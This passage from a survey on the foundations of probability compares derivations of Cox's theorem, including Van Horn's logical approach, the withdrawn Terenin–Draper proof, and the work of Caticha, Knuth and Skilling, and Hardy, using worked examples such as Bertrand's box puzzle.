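R4 ensures that different fractions correspond to different degrees of belief. For example, 2/3 and 3/4 equal 8/12 and 9/12. Given that exactly one of twelve cases holds, "one of the first eight" implies "one of the first nine" but not the reverse, so by R4 the degree of belief at 2/3 is strictly lower than at 3/4. The same argument applies to any two fractions from 0 to 1, so their degrees of belief have the same order as the fractions. This total order is derived, since R4 assumes only a partial order.

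Degrees of belief are always fractions here because a sentence contains finitely many symbols, which allow only finitely many cases, and each degree of belief is a ratio of two counts of cases. Infinitesimals cannot arise for the same reason. Van Horn handles problems with infinitely many outcomes by taking limits. For example, suppose a point (x, y) is chosen at random in the unit square and y is below x². To find how likely it is that y is also below (1 − x)², one can divide the square into ever finer grids and count cells, and the ratio tends to 1/4. If a limit is irrational, no sentence has it as a degree of belief, but some sentences have degrees of belief as close to it as one likes.

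The paper notes that a reasoner who distinguishes only true, false and undecided satisfies R1, R2 and R3. R4 takes the place of Aczél's assumption of strict increase. It also rules out every finite scale, because a long enough chain of sentences, each strictly implying the next, needs more degrees than the scale has.

R2 determines the numerical values, although it looks like the least controversial requirement. Suppose a reasoner believes every primitive claim to degree 0.3, independently of the others, and conditions in the ordinary way. These beliefs are ordinary probabilities and satisfy R1, R3 and R4. Now introduce t as an abbreviation for a. The case where a and t are both true has probability 0.09, and the case where both are false has 0.49, so belief in a drops from 0.3 to 0.09/0.58, or about 0.155, which violates R2. The drop occurs because this reasoner had already given t a probability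 of its own, so learning that t agrees with a is evidence about a. In Van Horn's system, symbols have no meaning until the premise gives them one. On that reading R2 is reasonable, and the reasoner's 0.3 is background information that belongs in the premise, where it can be expressed by listing ten cases and letting a be true in three of them.

Getting the right answer then depends on writing the premise correctly, which Van Horn illustrates with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. Three boxes each have two drawers, with one coin in each drawer. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds one of each. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. The box must hold either two gold coins or one of each, and counting only these two possibilities gives a probability of 1/2 that the other drawer holds gold. But listing the contents of all three boxes gives six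 possible cases, four of which have gold in the other drawer, so the probability is 2/3. Here the longer list is clearly right.

Shafer's Sirius example is less clear. With an empty premise, belief in "there is life" is 1/2. If we add that life needs a planet, three cases remain and life holds in one of them, so the belief is 1/3. If we instead add that life needs water and that water needs a planet, it is 1/4. Each extra necessary condition lowers the belief, even though someone who knows nothing about Sirius could have listed as many conditions as they liked. Van Horn can answer that these are different premises and so deserve different answers. Shafer would take this as a reason not to assign a number at all.

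In his work on logical probability, Carnap had raised another objection to counting cases equally, which was that it would make learning from experience impossible. Even after a thousand black ravens, the probability that the next one is black would still be 1/2. Van Horn's reply again uses the premise. Suppose each raven has two possible hidden states, and the premise contains three hypotheses, on which none, half or all of these states make a raven black. With two ravens there are twelve cases. The first raven is black in six of them, and both are black in five, so belief that the second is black rises from 1/2 to 5/6 after a black first raven.

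Under Van Horn's theorem, two people who would write down the same premise must give the same probability to rolling a six, whereas Cox's theorem allows one to say 1/6 and the other 1/2. Because Van Horn's conclusion is much stronger, his assumptions can hardly be weaker overall, but they are easier to accept for anyone who wants probability to be a branch of formal logic. In *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn presented the result as strengthening the case for "strong Bayesianism". It does so if all of a reasoner's information can be put into sentences, which the paper leaves as an open question. The paper also credits an earlier proof by Clayton and Waddington, who needed eleven assumptions but derived density and strict increase from them as theorems.

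### A withdrawn proof from repeated events

Besides adding their axiom about repeated runs, Terenin and Draper replaced the assumption that F is continuous with continuity along sequences of events. If the events in a sequence grow towards some event, the beliefs in them must rise towards the belief in that event. They then claimed to prove that F is strictly increasing, which Paris had assumed.

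*Rigorizing and Extending the Cox-Jaynes Derivation of Probability* first appeared in July 2015, and a shorter version followed in April 2017. Terenin withdrew the paper on 8 February 2020. According to the withdrawal notice, it contained a critical error that Terenin and Draper were "unable to repair without completely changing the framework". They did not say where the error lies.

The crude reasoner, who gives belief 1/2 to everything undecided, exposes at least one gap in a proof of this kind. The same F and S work for any finite number of throws of a die. For F, this is because "even on the first throw and above two on the second" is undecided if both parts are. With finitely many outcomes, a growing sequence of events eventually stops growing, so continuity along sequences holds trivially. The reasoner therefore meets the requirements, yet no rescaling turns these beliefs into probabilities.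 The proof derives strict increase from an infinite sequence of events, each strictly more credible than the one before, and finitely many throws of a die give no such sequence.

The axiom about repeated runs still excludes Halpern's reasoner, but it cannot replace strict increase, which must be assumed or derived from something like the bank statement.

### Starting with "or"

Ariel Caticha (2009) and, independently, Kevin Knuth and John Skilling (2012) followed the plan of Aczél's 1966 proof. They derived the sum rule from the associativity of "or" and the product rule from the distributive law for "and" and "or".

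Carrara's *The Inference Framework* (2022) presents Caticha's version in detail. Belief in "a and b" may at first depend on all four inputs that Van Horn considered in 2003. Special cases then rule out unsuitable subsets of these inputs one at a time. If a is a tautology, for example, a function of only the belief in a and the belief in a given b would give the same value for every b. The sum and product rules then follow much as they did for Aczél, and negation again needs no separate axiom.

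This route still uses continuity, since Carrara assumes it in one derivation and smoothness in another. The order assumption is also too weak for the proof. It requires that if a is at most as credible as b, then "a or c" is at most as credible as "b or c", where c excludes both. Carrara concludes that G is strictly increasing, but max, the rule of possibility theory, also satisfies this requirement and is not strictly increasing. The proof needs the stronger assumption that a strict difference between a and b remains strict after adding c.

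Knuth and Skilling do demand this, and they rely on neither continuity nor negation. They combine many copies of the same value and compare the totals, much as Hölder did. If the number of copies is unlimited, their proof also needs an Archimedean condition. The auditor's grave and slight doubts show why. Their addition is associative and preserves strict order, and if a grave doubt gets the number 1 and a slight one gets 0.001, ordinary addition reproduces the ranking as long as nobody combines more than 999 slight doubts. The numbers for 1,000 slight doubts add up to 1, the same as a grave doubt, so the ranking is lost. Any other positive number for the slight doubt also fails once enough of them are combined.

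Michael Hardy's scaled Boolean algebras (2002) have a more general starting point because, like Aleliunas, Hardy allows values that are only partially ordered. A claim that strictly implies another must have a lower value, which is Van Horn's R4, and negation must reverse the order, including negation within a larger claim. To get the numbers from 0 to 1, Hardy adds conditions on the scale. Dupré and Tipler regarded these conditions as density assumptions in another form, reasonable but hard to verify in practice, and considered divisibility as much a technical premise as differentiability. Their own theory makes a comparable assumption, however, since it admits p · I_A as an unknown for every real number p.

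### A continuous scale with unused values

Carrara also defended the use of a continuous scale for finite problems. In his account, Halpern objects that a finite set of propositions has only finitely many degrees of belief, so one may not assume, as Aczél's theorem does, that the values form an interval. Carrara replied that a finite problem can still have the whole interval as its scale, even if the beliefs that occur leave most of it unused.

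A scale can be continuous even if only some of its values are used, as with a thermometer that is read a few times a day. Halpern's example already has such a scale, since his reasoner's F is defined on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 1 and the beliefs use only some of them. But (3/5, 5/11, 11/19) is not a constrained triple, and defining F on the whole interval does not make it associative there.

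Carrara does have a reason to make F associative everywhere, though it isn't in the reply to Halpern. The first principle of his framework, universal applicability, requires the rules of inference to be the same for the stock market, medical trials and quantum mechanics. If that means a single F for every subject, then some subject will contain the missing chain, as under Van Horn's 2003 universality requirement, and the argument about unused values is no longer needed.

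Van Horn (2017) attributes much of the dispute over the counterexample to this point. Halpern assumed a separate belief function for each problem, while Jaynes assumed one function for all problems, with everything specific to a problem included in the evidence.

### The premises side by side

| Version | In place of a continuous F | Premise about order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupré and Tipler | a value for every real multiple of an indicator; changes of units | a quantity known to be no larger has no larger value | probability, without rescaling |
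| *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* | abbreviations and irrelevant information change no belief | strict implication means strictly lower belief | ratios of counted cases, all of them fractions |
| Terenin and Draper | same axioms for repeated runs; continuity along sequences of events | no strict premise | withdrawn in 2020 |
| Caticha, as in Carrara | nothing for "or", since G is continuous; the distributive law for "and" | G must be strictly increasing | probability after rescaling |
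| Knuth and Skilling | many copies of each value; Archimedean condition if unlimited | combining preserves strict order | probability after rescaling |
| Hardy | conditions on an abstract scale, such as divisibility | strict implication means strictly lower value | numbers from 0 to 1 |
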